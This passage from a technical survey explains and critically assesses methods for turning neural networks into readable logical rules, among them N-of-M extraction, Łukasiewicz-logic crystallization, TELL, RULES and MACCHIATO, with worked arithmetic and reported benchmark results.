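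The hidden units used tanh, which produces continuous activities, so Lu and colleagues rounded these to three typical values for the first unit, two for the second and three for the third. They then calculated the network's output for each of the 18 combinations. Three short rules covered all the combinations that led to Group A. One of these rules required the second hidden unit to be at 0 and the third at −1.

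The researchers then worked out which inputs produce each value. The second unit has the value 0 when salary is below 100,000 and age is below 40, and the third has the value −1 when the person earns no commission. Substituting these conditions gives the rule "if salary is below 100,000, there is no commission and age is below 40, then Group A". Substitution also produced a rule that required someone to be both under 40 and at least 60, which the researchers discarded as impossible. The four remaining rules were equivalent to the formula that had generated the data. A standard decision-tree program needed 18 rules for the same task.

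These rules describe the pruned and rounded network. Lu and colleagues checked that the network's accuracy stayed high after rounding, but some individual outputs may still have changed.

Some units still have too many inputs after pruning. Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, replaces each of these units with a small network. The new network has the same inputs as the unit, a new hidden layer, and one output for each of the unit's rounded values. Setiono trains it to predict which value the unit will take, prunes it, and extracts its rules. If a new hidden unit also has too many inputs, he splits it the same way, and continues until every hidden unit has few inputs.

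Hidden-unit splitting does not read rules directly from the unit, because it uses a new network as a surrogate for the unit. Lu and colleagues report that most of their problems did not require this step. One exception was a genetic classification task with 60 attributes.

### Tests on DNA

The best-known test of these methods is Towell and Shavlik's work on promoters and splice junctions, the two DNA tasks for which they had expert rules. Their promoter data had 106 examples, half of them promoters. For splice junctions, they drew 1,000 examples at random from 3,190.

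The expert rules alone classified 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples correctly. The 50% came from classifying every example as a non-promoter, which was correct for half of them. Towell and Shavlik used KBANN to turn the rules into networks, trained the networks and extracted new rules from them.

They evaluated the results by 10-fold cross-validation, which divides the examples into ten parts and uses each part to test a network trained on the other nine. They repeated this procedure eleven times for their 1991 paper and ten times for the fuller 1993 account.

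On new promoter examples, the N-of-M rules made significantly fewer errors than subset search and three learning programs that did not use neural networks. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the networks they came from. On splice junctions, the N-of-M rules again matched the networks and clearly beat subset search, but C4.5, a decision-tree program that used no expert rules, did about equally well. Training a network first would therefore have helped little if the only goal was an accurate set of rules for splice junctions.

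The N-of-M rules also agreed with the networks more often, matching them on 99% of promoter training examples and 93% of splice-junction training examples, compared with 87% and 86% for subset search. This is a lenient test, because the algorithm had used the same examples to refit the biases and choose which groups to drop. Most of the agreement also came from examples that both the network and the rules got right. When the network was wrong, the N-of-M rules gave the same answer in only 10% of promoter cases and 31% of splice-junction cases.

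The rule sets differed even more in length. For promoters, subset search produced an average of 322 rules containing 1,582 conditions. The N-of-M algorithm reduced a promoter network of about 3,000 links to a table of nine rules. One rule requires two binding sites, and each site has four alternative rules. Five of the nine are still weighted sums with a threshold. Towell and Shavlik describe the table as "somewhat murky" and add that it resembles the weight matrices biologists already use.

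They also ran tests on artificial problems with known correct rules. They spoiled the starting rules by adding, deleting or swapping conditions, trained networks from them, and checked whether extraction recovered the originals. On the simpler problem, the N-of-M algorithm recovered the original rules in four of five versions and added some useless conditions in the fifth. The harder problem required exactly two of six conditions to be true. In seven of 15 versions, the network failed to learn even its training examples, so there was nothing useful to extract. Whenever the algorithm learned the concept, its rules were correct. Alexander and Mozer later recovered the same rule by template matching, from a network with two hidden units that stood for "at least 2" and "at least 3".

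This is good evidence that N-of-M extraction works on small networks that start from roughly correct rules, but weaker evidence that it works on other networks and tasks. Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that DNA may suit the method unusually well, because a protein can attach to a promoter when enough of several possible bonds form, which is an N-of-M condition.

### Deep convolutional networks

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested N-of-M rules on networks that did not start from expert rules. A convolutional network, commonly used for images, applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, to each patch of an image. Its last layer is usually a softmax layer, which turns scores into a probability for each class.

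Units in such networks often take more than two values, so the method first chooses a cut-off for each one. For a hidden unit, this is the value that best separates the network's predicted classes on a sample of images. The method then chooses cut-offs for the unit's inputs in a similar way and negates every input with a negative weight. It ranks the inputs by the size of their weights and tries every rule of the form "at least M of the top N". This reduces an exponential search to about n² rules for a unit with n inputs. The search is guaranteed to include the best M-of-N rule if the inputs can occur in any combination, but it may miss that rule if the inputs are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are.

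To choose among these rules, the method minimises E + βC. E is the share of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree, C is the rule's complexity, and β sets how heavily complexity counts. Complexity depends on the length of the rule when someone writes it out with "and" and "or":

C = log[M × (N choose M)] / log[largest possible value for that number of inputs]

Z's rule expands into three pairs, or six conditions in all, while the longest possible rule for seven inputs has 140 conditions. The complexity of Z's rule is therefore log 6/log 140, or about 0.36, and its error is zero. The weights determine which rules the method considers, but it chooses the cut-offs and the final rule by fitting the unit's behaviour on the data.

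Odense and d'Avila Garcez trained three networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and a softmax layer. They applied each layer's rules to the network's actual activities in the layer below, so that errors wouldn't accumulate.

The final layer was the easiest to read. With a mild penalty on complexity, the MNIST rules matched the output units on 98.7% of examples at a complexity of 0.06. For similar networks, the match was 98.8% at the same complexity on pictures of clothing and 99.9% at 0.024 on photographs of faces. Some rules needed only three of the 128 units in the layer below. For comparison, a rule that always predicted "off" would match an MNIST output unit about 90% of the time, because each digit makes up about a tenth of the images.

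Rules were much harder to extract from the hidden layers. The 128-unit layer was the worst in the two networks with ordinary end-to-end training. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think many of its inputs are too weak individually to belong in a rule but strong enough together to change the result. Small weights cause the same problem for subset search and template matching. The convolutional layers did better, especially with tanh units, whose rules could be much simpler than those for ReLU units without losing much accuracy. The researchers suggest this is because tanh levels off at both ends, which leaves fewer inputs with a marginal influence.

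The training method also affected how easily the layers could be described. The third network was an autoencoder, whose first three layers learned to reproduce the image before a softmax layer learned to classify it. Its hidden layers were generally easier to describe than those of the other two networks. Readable final layers were common in these experiments, but no rule of any complexity accurately described the autoencoder's softmax layer.

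A better search might find better rules. On small networks, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their method with CORELS, a program that finds the best possible rule list within set limits. Their rules were about 0.7 to 3 percentage points less accurate than those from CORELS at similar complexity, so restricting the search to N-of-M rules reduced accuracy only slightly there. CORELS ran out of memory on a promoter network with 25 hidden units, and nobody has made the same comparison for the large layers where the rules performed worst. The researchers leave open whether the obstacle is the method or the networks.

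Few of the original methods remain in regular use. Odense and d'Avila Garcez wrote in 2020 that researchers had forgotten N-of-M rules since the early days of the field, that decompositional extraction had mostly been limited to shallow networks, and that newer work favoured methods that ignore a model's internal units. They still see a narrower role for the older approach, which is to extract rules from the final layer, where they are short, and use visual methods to show which parts of an image activate the few hidden units in those rules.

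## How can training turn units into exact logical connectives?

Subset search, N-of-M extraction and template matching use the weights that training produced and often have to approximate. Training can instead push the weights towards −1, 0 and 1. With the right bias and activation function, a unit with such weights computes a logical connective exactly, even for inputs between true and false. Castro and Trillas described this link between neural networks and Łukasiewicz logic in *The Logic of Neural Networks* (1998). Carlos Leandro turned it into a training method in 2009, and his *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* adapts the method to deeper networks.

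### A logic with degrees of truth

Classical logic has two truth values, 0 and 1. Łukasiewicz logic, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, also allows every number in between. It has four main connectives:

| Connective | Definition | x = 1, y = 0 | x = 0.7, y = 0.6 | x = y = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ⊗ y ("and") | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| x ⊕ y ("or") | min(1, x + y) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
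| x ⇒ y ("if x, then y") | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| ¬x ("not x") | 1 − x | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

When every input is 0 or 1, the connectives give the same answers as in classical logic. For values in between, they behave more like sums. Two statements with truth value 0.5 give 1 when joined by "or" and 0 when joined by "and". Repeating a statement can also change the result. In classical logic "A and A" is equivalent to A, but here 0.7 ⊗ 0.7 is 0.4.

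Each definition adds or subtracts the inputs and, where necessary, cuts the result off at 0 or 1. A unit with a clipped ReLU activation does the same thing. Its output is ψ(z), where

ψ(z) = min(1, max(0, z))

### From unit to connective

Suppose a unit has two inputs, x and y, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. Its output is ψ(x + y − 1). Neither input can exceed 1, so x + y − 1 cannot exceed 1 and the upper cut-off never applies. The output is therefore max(0, x + y − 1), which is the definition of x ⊗ y. If the bias is 0 instead, the sum x + y cannot fall below 0, so the lower cut-off never applies. The output is then min(1, x + y), which is x ⊕ y.

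A weight of −1 negates an input. Putting 1 − x in place of x in the definition of "and" gives

¬x ⊗ y = max(0, (1 − x) + y − 1) = max(0, y − x)

This is a unit with weights of −1 and 1 and a bias of 0. The same weights with a bias of 1 give min(1, 1 − x + y), which is both ¬x ⊕ y and x ⇒ y.

*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction Using Łukasiewicz Logics* (Leandro, 2016) states the general result as a classification proposition. Let n be the number of weights equal to −1 and p the number equal to 1. An input with a weight of 0 has no effect.

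- If the bias is 1 − p, the unit joins all its inputs with "and", after negating those with a weight of −1.
- If the bias is n, the unit joins the same inputs with "or".

For example, suppose a unit has weights of −1, 1 and 1 on x₁, x₂ and x₃. Here n is 1 and p is 2, so a bias of −1 should give ¬x₁ ⊗ x₂ ⊗ x₃. To check this, first combine x₂ and x₃, which gives max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1). Combining the result with ¬x₁ subtracts x₁ and cuts the answer off at 0 again:

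max(0, max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1) − x₁) = max(0, x₂ + x₃ − x₁ − 1)

The inner cut-off makes no difference, because both sides are 0 whenever x₂ + x₃ − 1 is negative. The right side is the unit's output. With x₁ = 0.2, x₂ = 0.9 and x₃ = 0.8, applying the connectives in turn gives 0.7 and then 0.5, and the unit gives 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.5.

Reading units as Łukasiewicz formulas does not require assuming that each unit is either on or off. Unit Z's activity of 0.40 was a problem for the next layer because Z's rule allowed only "true" and "false". A Łukasiewicz formula gives the intermediate value itself, so the next unit's formula can use it without error.

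### Units that fit no connective

To act as a logical connective, a unit needs a bias that matches its whole-number weights. The unit with weights of −1, 1 and 1 always outputs 0 if its bias is −2 or lower, and always outputs 1 if its bias is 2 or higher. Of the three biases in between, −1 gives "and", 1 gives "or", and 0 gives neither. In general, a unit with m inputs has m whole-number biases at which its output varies, and only the lowest and the highest give a connective.

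The rule for Z, "at least 2 of A, C, F", is neither "and" nor "or". For inputs of 0 or 1, a unit with weights of 1 on A, C and F and a bias of −1 computes it exactly. With the same weights, "and" would need a bias of −2 and "or" a bias of 0.

Leandro deals with such units by rewriting them. The program splits the unit into a chain of two-input units, divides the bias between them, and tries every split in which neither part is constant. If all the resulting formulas are equivalent, the unit is a connective. Otherwise, the program keeps the closest formula. It measures closeness by a similarity λ:

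λ = e^(−mean absolute error)

The mean covers a grid of possible inputs, and λ is 1 when the formula and the unit agree on the whole grid.

For the rule "at least 2 of A, C, F", rewriting produces candidates such as A ⊗ (C ⊕ F) and A ⊕ (C ⊗ F). The first is wrong when only C and F are true, and the second when only A is true. Leandro works through the same unit with one input negated. Each of his candidates is wrong for one of the eight combinations of inputs, so λ is e^(−0.125), or about 0.88.

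An error in one unit does not always reach the output. *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Fuzzy Logics* (Leandro, 2018) describes a network that correctly classified all 8,124 mushrooms in a standard dataset as edible or poisonous. The replacement for one of its hidden units was off by 0.07 on average, but the formula for the whole network misclassified only 40 mushrooms.

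Approximation is often unnecessary in any case. A theorem that McNaughton published in 1951 implies that every unit with whole-number weights and bias has an exact Łukasiewicz formula, although the formula may repeat some inputs. For the unit above, it is

(F ⊕ (A ⊗ C)) ⊗ (A ⊕ C)

If A + C is at least 1, the second bracket is 1 and the first is min(1, F + A + C − 1). If A + C is less than 1, the first bracket is F, and combining it with A + C gives max(0, F + A + C − 1). Both results match the unit's output. McNaughton's theorem rules out Leandro's conclusion that these networks can express more than the logic can.

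When inputs are either true or false, every unit with weights of −1 and 1 and a bias of b can be read even more briefly, as an exact N-of-M rule. It outputs 1 exactly when at least n − b + 1 of its m conditions hold, where n is the number of weights equal to −1. The condition for an input x is "x" if its weight is 1 and "not x" if its weight is −1.

### Three routes to whole-number weights

Ordinary training changes weights by small amounts, and nothing in it makes them settle on whole numbers. Crystallization pushes the weights to whole numbers. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* counts a network as crystallized when the squared distances between its weights and the nearest whole numbers add up to less than 0.001.

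Rounding all the weights at the end can ruin a network, so the method first bends them gradually. For a weight w between 0 and 1, the bending function amounts to sinᵏ(πw/2), where a higher exponent k bends the weights more strongly. With k = 2, it moves 0.8 to 0.90 and 0.2 to 0.10. The exponent then rises to 4, 8 and 16. As k grows, the formula tends to 0 for every weight below 1, although the paper describes the limit as ordinary rounding. After one pass through the four exponents, a weight of 0.8 ends at 0.99, while a weight of 0.6 ends at 0, even though it started closer to 1.

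The first route to crystallization is the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, a method for minimising squared errors. At each step, it calculates the current errors e and a matrix J, which shows how each error would change with each weight. It then changes all the weights together:

Δw = −(JᵀJ + μI)⁻¹Jᵀe

I is the identity matrix, and μ is the damping factor. A large μ gives short steps, and a small μ lets the algorithm jump close to a solution. Leandro's earlier versions used the diagonal of JᵀJ in place of I. That diagonal is tiny when the weights start near zero, so the damping nearly vanished, and weights of about 0.1 could change by about 47. The 2026 version corrects this, but the algorithm may still converge to weights far from whole numbers.

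Leandro's earlier program discarded any network that performed badly before or after rounding and started again, with a larger network if necessary. It recovered a formula with six variables from a truth table of 4,096 rows. It could not recover every formula exactly, because it allowed only three hidden layers. For one longer formula, it found a substitute that is equivalent in classical logic but differs slightly for intermediate truth values.

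Straight-through estimation, the second route, keeps two versions of each weight. The network calculates its output with a rounded version, which is 1 if the stored weight is above ⅓, −1 if it is below −⅓, and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the stored weight as if it had not been rounded. A stored weight of 0.30 counts as 0, but an increase of 0.05 takes it above ⅓, and the network starts using 1. The final weights are always whole numbers, but many of them may be non-zero, and the method does not push the biases towards the two values that give a connective.

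The third route, proximal regularization, adds two penalties to the training error:

λₛ × (sum of |w|) + λₐ × (sum of w²(1 − w²))

The factors λₛ and λₐ set the strength of the penalties and are unrelated to the similarity λ. The first penalty favours weights of zero. The second is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and highest at about ±0.71. For the first 65% of training, the program minimises only the error. It then introduces the penalties and eventually makes them ten times stronger. At the end, it clips the weights to the range from −1 to 1 and rounds them.

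This method also produces whole numbers every time, and it often leaves few links to read. But it can remove too many links, because both penalties pull a weight of 0.6 towards 0. If enough useful weights disappear, the network gives the same answer to every case.

### Merge units in residual blocks

A deeper network has more units that could fail to become connectives. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* addresses this with residual blocks, a common deep learning design that adds a layer's input to its output. A merge unit combines the two by computing ψ(f + h + b), where f is the layer's output and h is the layer's input, carried past the layer by a shortcut.

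Both of the merge unit's weights are 1 by design, so only its bias b can vary. By the two-input proof above, a bias of −1 gives f ⊗ h ("and") and a bias of 0 gives f ⊕ h ("or"). Any other whole number makes the output constant. This holds whatever weights the layer inside the block has.

The proof requires f and h to lie between 0 and 1, so the layer's output has to stay in that range. It doesn't establish what f means, because the design guarantees only the connections between blocks, and training determines their contents. If the units inside the block fit no connective, a reader knows only that the network combines h with something not yet interpreted.

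In one test, on the Heart Disease data described below, Levenberg–Marquardt training crystallized nine of ten networks with residual connections and none of ten without them.

### Results on six datasets

The 2026 paper compares the three routes on six public datasets, with ten trials per route on each. Mushroom, Heart Disease and Breast Cancer contain real or realistic records. The three MONK problems are artificial tasks of deciding whether an imaginary robot belongs to a class. The table gives the mean accuracy on test cases and, for Levenberg–Marquardt training with residual connections, the number of trials that crystallized. Every trial of the other two routes crystallized.

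| Dataset | Levenberg–Marquardt | Crystallized | Straight-through | Proximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 66.8% | 6 of 10 | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Heart Disease | 57.0% | 9 of 10 | 60.7% | 60.0% |
| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 7 of 10 | 60.0% | 55.8% |
| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 7 of 10 | 70.4% | 67.1% |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 10 of 10 | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| Breast Cancer | 63.2% (before rounding) | 0 of 10 | 57.2% | 63.2% |

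These accuracies are low. About 60% of the Heart Disease test patients were healthy, so a program that called everyone healthy would do about as well as the best method there. On MONK-2, always answering "no" is correct for 67.1% of robots, which is exactly the proximal score. The paper reports that the proximal networks ended up giving a constant answer on every dataset except MONK-1.

Ordinary networks had solved the MONK problems decades earlier. Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991) report in *The MONK's Problems* that standard backpropagation scored 100% on the first two problems and 93.1% on the third, or 97.2% with a penalty on large weights. The comparison with the 2026 figures is not quite fair, because those are averages that include failed trials, while in 1991 specialists presented their own methods. But the 40-percentage-point gap on MONK-1 is too large to ignore.

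The averages were also low on simple, noise-free data. In a separate test, the 2026 paper used truth tables generated from two short Łukasiewicz formulas. Levenberg–Marquardt training recovered one formula exactly in one of ten trials and the other in five. For the second formula, all ten proximal networks output zero in every case.

Across the 180 trials on the six datasets, the paper identifies only one formula that could be read without approximation. It came from a Levenberg–Marquardt trial on MONK-3 and scored 97.2%, compared with the 71.4% average for the same method and dataset. In the other crystallized networks for the MONK problems, units with whole-number weights and biases still have exact N-of-M readings even when they fit no connective, because the inputs are all yes-or-no. However, most of these networks had low accuracy.

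Network size also limits Levenberg–Marquardt training, which has to invert a matrix that grows with the number of weights. The Mushroom data, with 111 inputs, already required a shortcut.

### The Heart Disease formula

The paper also presents a formula for Heart Disease with an accuracy of 85.0%. It uses five of the 22 available inputs, all scaled from 0 to 1: resting blood pressure (P), a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise (S), the number of narrowed major vessels (V), maximum heart rate (H), and whether the patient falls into the "asymptomatic" category of chest pain (N). After moving the negations inwards, the formula is

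disease = (P ⊕ S ⊕ V) ⊗ (¬H ⊕ V ⊕ N)

The network predicts disease when the result is above 0.5. Suppose a patient has P = 0.6, S = 0.3, V = 0, H = 0.5 and N = 0. The first bracket is 0.9 and the second is 0.5, so the result is 0.4 and the prediction is "healthy". If V rises to one-third, the brackets become 1 and 0.83, and the prediction changes to "disease".

Anyone can check this arithmetic, but ⊕ is not an ordinary "or". The first bracket can be completely true even when none of its three conditions is completely true, because their moderate values add up. The formula is closer to a points score with upper and lower limits than to a rule a doctor would state in words.

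The formula's origin is also unclear. The paper attributes it to a proximal trial, but all ten proximal trials on this dataset scored 60.0%, so the network that scored 85.0% cannot be one of them. All three of the formula's units satisfy the classification proposition, which would make it a second formula readable without approximation, but the paper reports only one. The paper also reports a test set of 61 patients, 37 of them healthy, but its percentages fit 60 patients with 36 healthy. Even if the 85.0% score is correct, its 95% confidence interval with 60 patients is about 74% to 92%.

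### The MONK-3 formula

The MONK-3 formula is

¬(body shape ⊕ jacket colour)

It names two attributes without specifying their values. An octagonal body and a blue jacket are the only pair of values that gives the reported accuracy, so the formula puts a robot in the class if its body is not octagonal and its jacket is not blue.

In the small network that produced the formula, one hidden unit computes y, which is "octagonal body or blue jacket". The shortcut ended up carrying y too, so the merge unit computes y ⊗ y, and the output unit negates the result. y ⊗ y differs from y when y is between 0 and 1, but every input here is 0 or 1, so the short formula matches the network exactly.

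The formula is wrong for 2.8% of the test robots. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* attributes these errors to label noise, because the creators of MONK-3 deliberately mislabeled about 5% of its examples. But Thrun and colleagues added the noise only to the training set, where six of the 122 labels are wrong. OpenML, a public collection of datasets, also says the noise was added to the training set. The test set contains all 432 possible robots, correctly labeled.

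The published rule for MONK-3 accounts for the errors. A robot belongs to the class if its jacket is green and it is holding a sword, or if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal. The formula contains only the second part. Most robots with a green jacket and a sword satisfy that part too, but those with an octagonal body do not:

| Robots | Number | Published rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
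| Body not octagonal, jacket not blue | 216 | In the class | In the class |
| Octagonal body, green jacket, holding a sword | 12 | In the class | Not in the class |
| All others | 204 | Not in the class | Not in the class |

The 12 robots in the second row are every combination of three head shapes, smiling or not, and wearing a tie or not. They are 2.8% of the 432 robots, which accounts for the whole error.

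Results from 1991 support this explanation. The rule-learning program AQ17-FCLS found the same single condition for membership, "body not octagonal and jacket not blue", and also scored 97.2%. Another program, AQ14-NT, found both parts of the rule and scored 100%, which would have been almost impossible if the test labels had contained errors.

Noise may still have made the missing part harder to learn. In the rules of a third program, AQ17-HCI, the condition closest to the missing part covered only three training examples, while six had false labels. A learner could easily have treated those three as errors.

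The formula therefore matches the network exactly, with 100% fidelity, but its accuracy on the task is 97.2% because the network learned an incomplete rule. An engineer can use the formula to correct the network. A new unit with weights of 1 on "green jacket" and "sword" and a bias of −1 computes the missing condition, and a final "or" unit can combine its output with the existing one. The corrected network would classify all 432 robots correctly.

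## Can a network be built so that each unit is a rule or a gate?

A designer can restrict a network's units from the start so that each one can be read as a rule or works as part of a logic gate, whatever training does to it. Crystallization instead starts with flexible units and pushes their weights towards values that fit a connective, which often fails. TELL, RULES, certified ReLU networks and differentiable logic-gate networks all restrict their units from the start, in different ways and with different drawbacks.

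### TELL: positive weights and a sorted search

TELL, the Transparent Explainable Logic Layer, is a layer of logistic units with two restrictions: every input is 0 or 1, and every weight is positive. The bias can take any value. AIhub's *TELL* (2025), a summary by one of the designers, explains that these restrictions make each unit monotonic, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output.

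A logistic unit's activity is above one half exactly when its weighted sum, including the bias b, is positive. To read the unit, a program therefore looks for sets of inputs whose weights add up to more than −b. This is subset search, but positive weights make it simpler. AIhub's example has weights of 5, 2 and 2 on x₁, x₂ and x₃ and a bias of −2.5, so a set must exceed 2.5. The program sorts the weights and starts with the heaviest:

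1. x₁ alone gives 5, so "x₁" is a rule. Adding x₂ or x₃ cannot switch the unit off again, so there is no need to try larger sets that contain x₁.
2. x₂ alone gives 2, which is too little. Adding x₃ gives 4, so "x₂ and x₃" is a rule.
3. x₃ alone gives 2, and there are no lighter weights left to add.

The search produces "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)" after trying four sets instead of seven. Sorting also ensures that every condition in a rule is necessary. The last input added has the smallest weight in its set, and the set fell short without it, so the set would also fall short without any input of larger weight.

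This can make the search much shorter. Unit Z, with three weights of 6.1, four of 1.1 and a threshold of 10.9, already meets TELL's restrictions. If the program also abandons any set that would stay below the threshold even with all the lighter weights added, it needs to examine only eight of Z's 127 non-empty sets.

However, a search always takes at least as long as listing the rules it has to produce. A unit with 20 equal weights that fires when at least ten inputs are true yields 184,756 separate "and" rules, although a single N-of-M rule would cover them all.

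Positive weights also limit what a unit can compute. A TELL unit cannot represent "A and not H" unless the data include a separate input for "not H". Adding a negated copy of every input solves this, but doubles the number of weights. AIhub gives no accuracy figures, so it does not show how much the restrictions reduce accuracy on real data.

The designers contrast TELL with Logic Explained Networks, an earlier method whose formulas are derived after training and may not match the network perfectly. TELL's rules do match a single layer if its outputs are rounded to 0 or 1. Without rounding, the example unit outputs 0.82 in its weakest firing case and 0.38 in its strongest silent case, so a second TELL layer would have the same problem as a unit that receives Z's activity.

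### RULES: hidden units as the conditions of a rule

*What Comes Next and Why* (Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken, 2026) presents RULES, a network that predicts the next event in a sequence, such as a customer's next purchase. Each unit in its first hidden layer checks whether a particular event happened within a particular period, for example whether the customer bought a computer case 1–43 days ago. The unit has one weight for every possible event, and the largest weight determines which event it checks. Two other numbers set the start and end of the period.

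Each unit in the second hidden layer joins some of these checks with "and" to form the antecedent of a rule. For every antecedent that holds, the softmax output layer adds a set of scores to the possible next events.

Hard on-or-off units are difficult to train, so RULES starts with smooth ones and gradually sharpens them. A number called the temperature, τ, controls the sharpness. The activity of a second-layer unit is

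s( (1/τ) × [sum of Uᵢ(pᵢ + τ/2 − 1)] − log τ )

where s is the logistic function, pᵢ is the result of check i, and Uᵢ is the weight on that check, which cannot be negative. Suppose a unit has weights of 2.2 on "computer case" and 1.9 on "processor". At τ = 1, its activity is 0.89 if both checks succeed and 0.54 if only the processor is missing. At τ = 0.1, with the same weights, the two activities are 0.99 and less than one in a million.

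As τ approaches 0, the unit becomes an exact "and" of every check with a positive weight. The sizes of the weights no longer matter, so reading the antecedent requires no search. After training, the researchers replace the smooth units with their logical equivalents.

The consequent of a rule is harder to read, because it is a list of scores. One of the paper's illustrations includes these two rules:

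| Source of the score | Motherboard | Power supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: computer case 3–15 days ago | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Rule 2: computer case 1–43 days ago and processor 2–21 days ago | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Bias, always added | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The extraction program writes rule 2 as "then motherboard or power supply" because the two scores are close. The power supply scores higher when only rule 2 applies, at 2.2 to 1.9, but the motherboard scores higher when both rules apply, at 4.8 to 2.4. The program writes each rule's antecedent exactly, but the consequent summarises scores that also depend on which other rules apply.

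### What clean-up changes in RULES

Learned rules are often more complicated than necessary. Bauerschmidt and colleagues first simplify them without changing the network's behaviour on the data. They remove units that are always on or always off, delete checks that a stricter check makes redundant, and merge units with identical antecedents.

The program then simplifies the rules further using the training data. If two checks in a rule always give the same result on those data, the program drops one. It can also merge overlapping periods. For example, a rule might require an event 1–5 steps ago and the same event 3–7 steps ago. The program can replace both checks with "3–5 steps ago" if the new rule still covers every case in which the original correctly predicted the next event. The two versions aren't logically equivalent, because occurrences one and seven steps ago would satisfy only the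 original. Finally, the program narrows each period as far as the correctly predicted cases allow.

These changes shorten the antecedents and stop some rules from applying when they shouldn't. The researchers put the simplified antecedents back into the hidden layers and retrain only the output layer. Fewer rules then contribute to each prediction. The final network typically has a few dozen rules with one to five conditions each, and usually no more than four apply at once. The new antecedents still describe the network directly because they are part of it, but this network differs from the one produced by the first round of training.

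Bauerschmidt and colleagues suggest two reasons why the periods start out too wide. The smooth network may already fit the data well with wide periods, and sharpening then weakens the training signal that could have narrowed them. They add that the problem gets worse when the network predicts an event from "entangled combinations" of rules rather than individual ones. This doesn't establish how often units are entangled. If they are right, a unit can have an exact condition before clean-up and still have an effect that makes sense only together with other units.

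The table gives the accuracy of the cleaned-up network on test data. RUNES combines RULES with a residual network, which is opaque and adds corrections to the scores. The transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is also opaque and is included for comparison.

| Dataset | Rules in RULES | RULES | RUNES | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public holidays | 26 | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
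| Bach chorales | 33 | 21.0% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Software commits | 51 | 19.6% | 18.3% | 20.1% |
| Steel rolling mill | 77 | 34.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Amazon purchases | 42 | 6.5% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

The accuracy lost by making a network readable varies widely between datasets. RULES is close to the transformer on holidays and commits, but it gets less than half as many predictions right as the transformer on the rolling mill and Amazon data. RUNES recovers most of the difference by adding a part that nobody can read as rules. On Amazon, the rules cover only 17% of test predictions, so the readable part adds nothing specific to the rest.

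Other rule-like models must be large to be accurate. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reaches 68.8% accuracy on the rolling mill data, but its trees amount to 640,723 rules.

### Certified ReLU networks: learn the circuit first

MACCHIATO, the method in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026), first learns a Boolean circuit, a set of logic gates wired together, and then converts it into a ReLU network. This reverses the usual order, so the rules don't have to be extracted from the network afterwards.

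MACCHIATO works with yes-or-no inputs and starts from examples that cover part of a truth table. It looks for the most influential inputs, those that most often change the answer when flipped alone. ESPRESSO, a standard program for simplifying logic, then produces a formula with "and", "or" and "not" that uses only those few inputs. MACCHIATO compares the formula's answers with the examples and fits a second formula to the mistakes. Wherever the second formula is true, it flips the first one's answer. The process can continue up to a set number of stages.

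Flipping an answer in this way is an "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Two-input AND and XOR gates can be written with a single ReLU:

AND(x, y) = ReLU(x + y − 1)

XOR(x, y) = x + y − 2 × ReLU(x + y − 1)

The first four rows of this table cover every possible input of 0s and 1s, so they prove that both formulas are correct for such inputs. The last two rows show what happens for values between 0 and 1.

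| x | y | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

When both inputs are 0.5, the XOR formula gives a definite "true" even though neither input is clearly true or false. Small deviations from 1 also add up in the general formula for an "and" of r inputs, ReLU(sum − r + 1). Ten inputs of 0.9 give exactly 0, as if the condition had clearly failed. For inputs between 0 and 1, the AND formula is the same as the "and" of Łukasiewicz logic. Ghoukasian and Kratsios, however, claim a logical meaning only for 0s and 1s.

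The XOR formula adds x and y outside the ReLU because a single ReLU unit can output neither XOR nor "or". To output "x or y", a unit with bias b must give 0 when both inputs are 0, so b must be 0 or less. It must also give 1 when only one input is true, so each weight must be 1 − b. But then two true inputs give 2 − b, which is at least 2 instead of 1. The same argument rules out XOR, where two true inputs should give 0. The researchers build their "or" gate from two units, as ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 1), so neither unit is an "or" gate by itself.

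### What the certificate guarantees

The finished network is guaranteed to give the same output as the circuit for every combination of 0s and 1s. This follows from the gate formulas, so it needs no testing. The network always has five layers after the input, with 2B, 2P, 2M, M and 1 units, where B is the number of inputs, P is the total number of "and" terms, and M is the number of stages. With 20 inputs, 100 terms and 20 stages, these layers have 301 units in total.

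A separate guarantee limits the circuit's expected error on the function it is meant to learn, and the limit shrinks as the number of examples grows. This guarantee applies to a version of the method that uses fresh examples at every stage. It assumes that MACCHIATO can reliably identify the influential inputs and that the mistakes left at each stage depend on only a few inputs. The network matches the circuit exactly even when these conditions don't hold, so a network certified to match its circuit can still give wrong answers.

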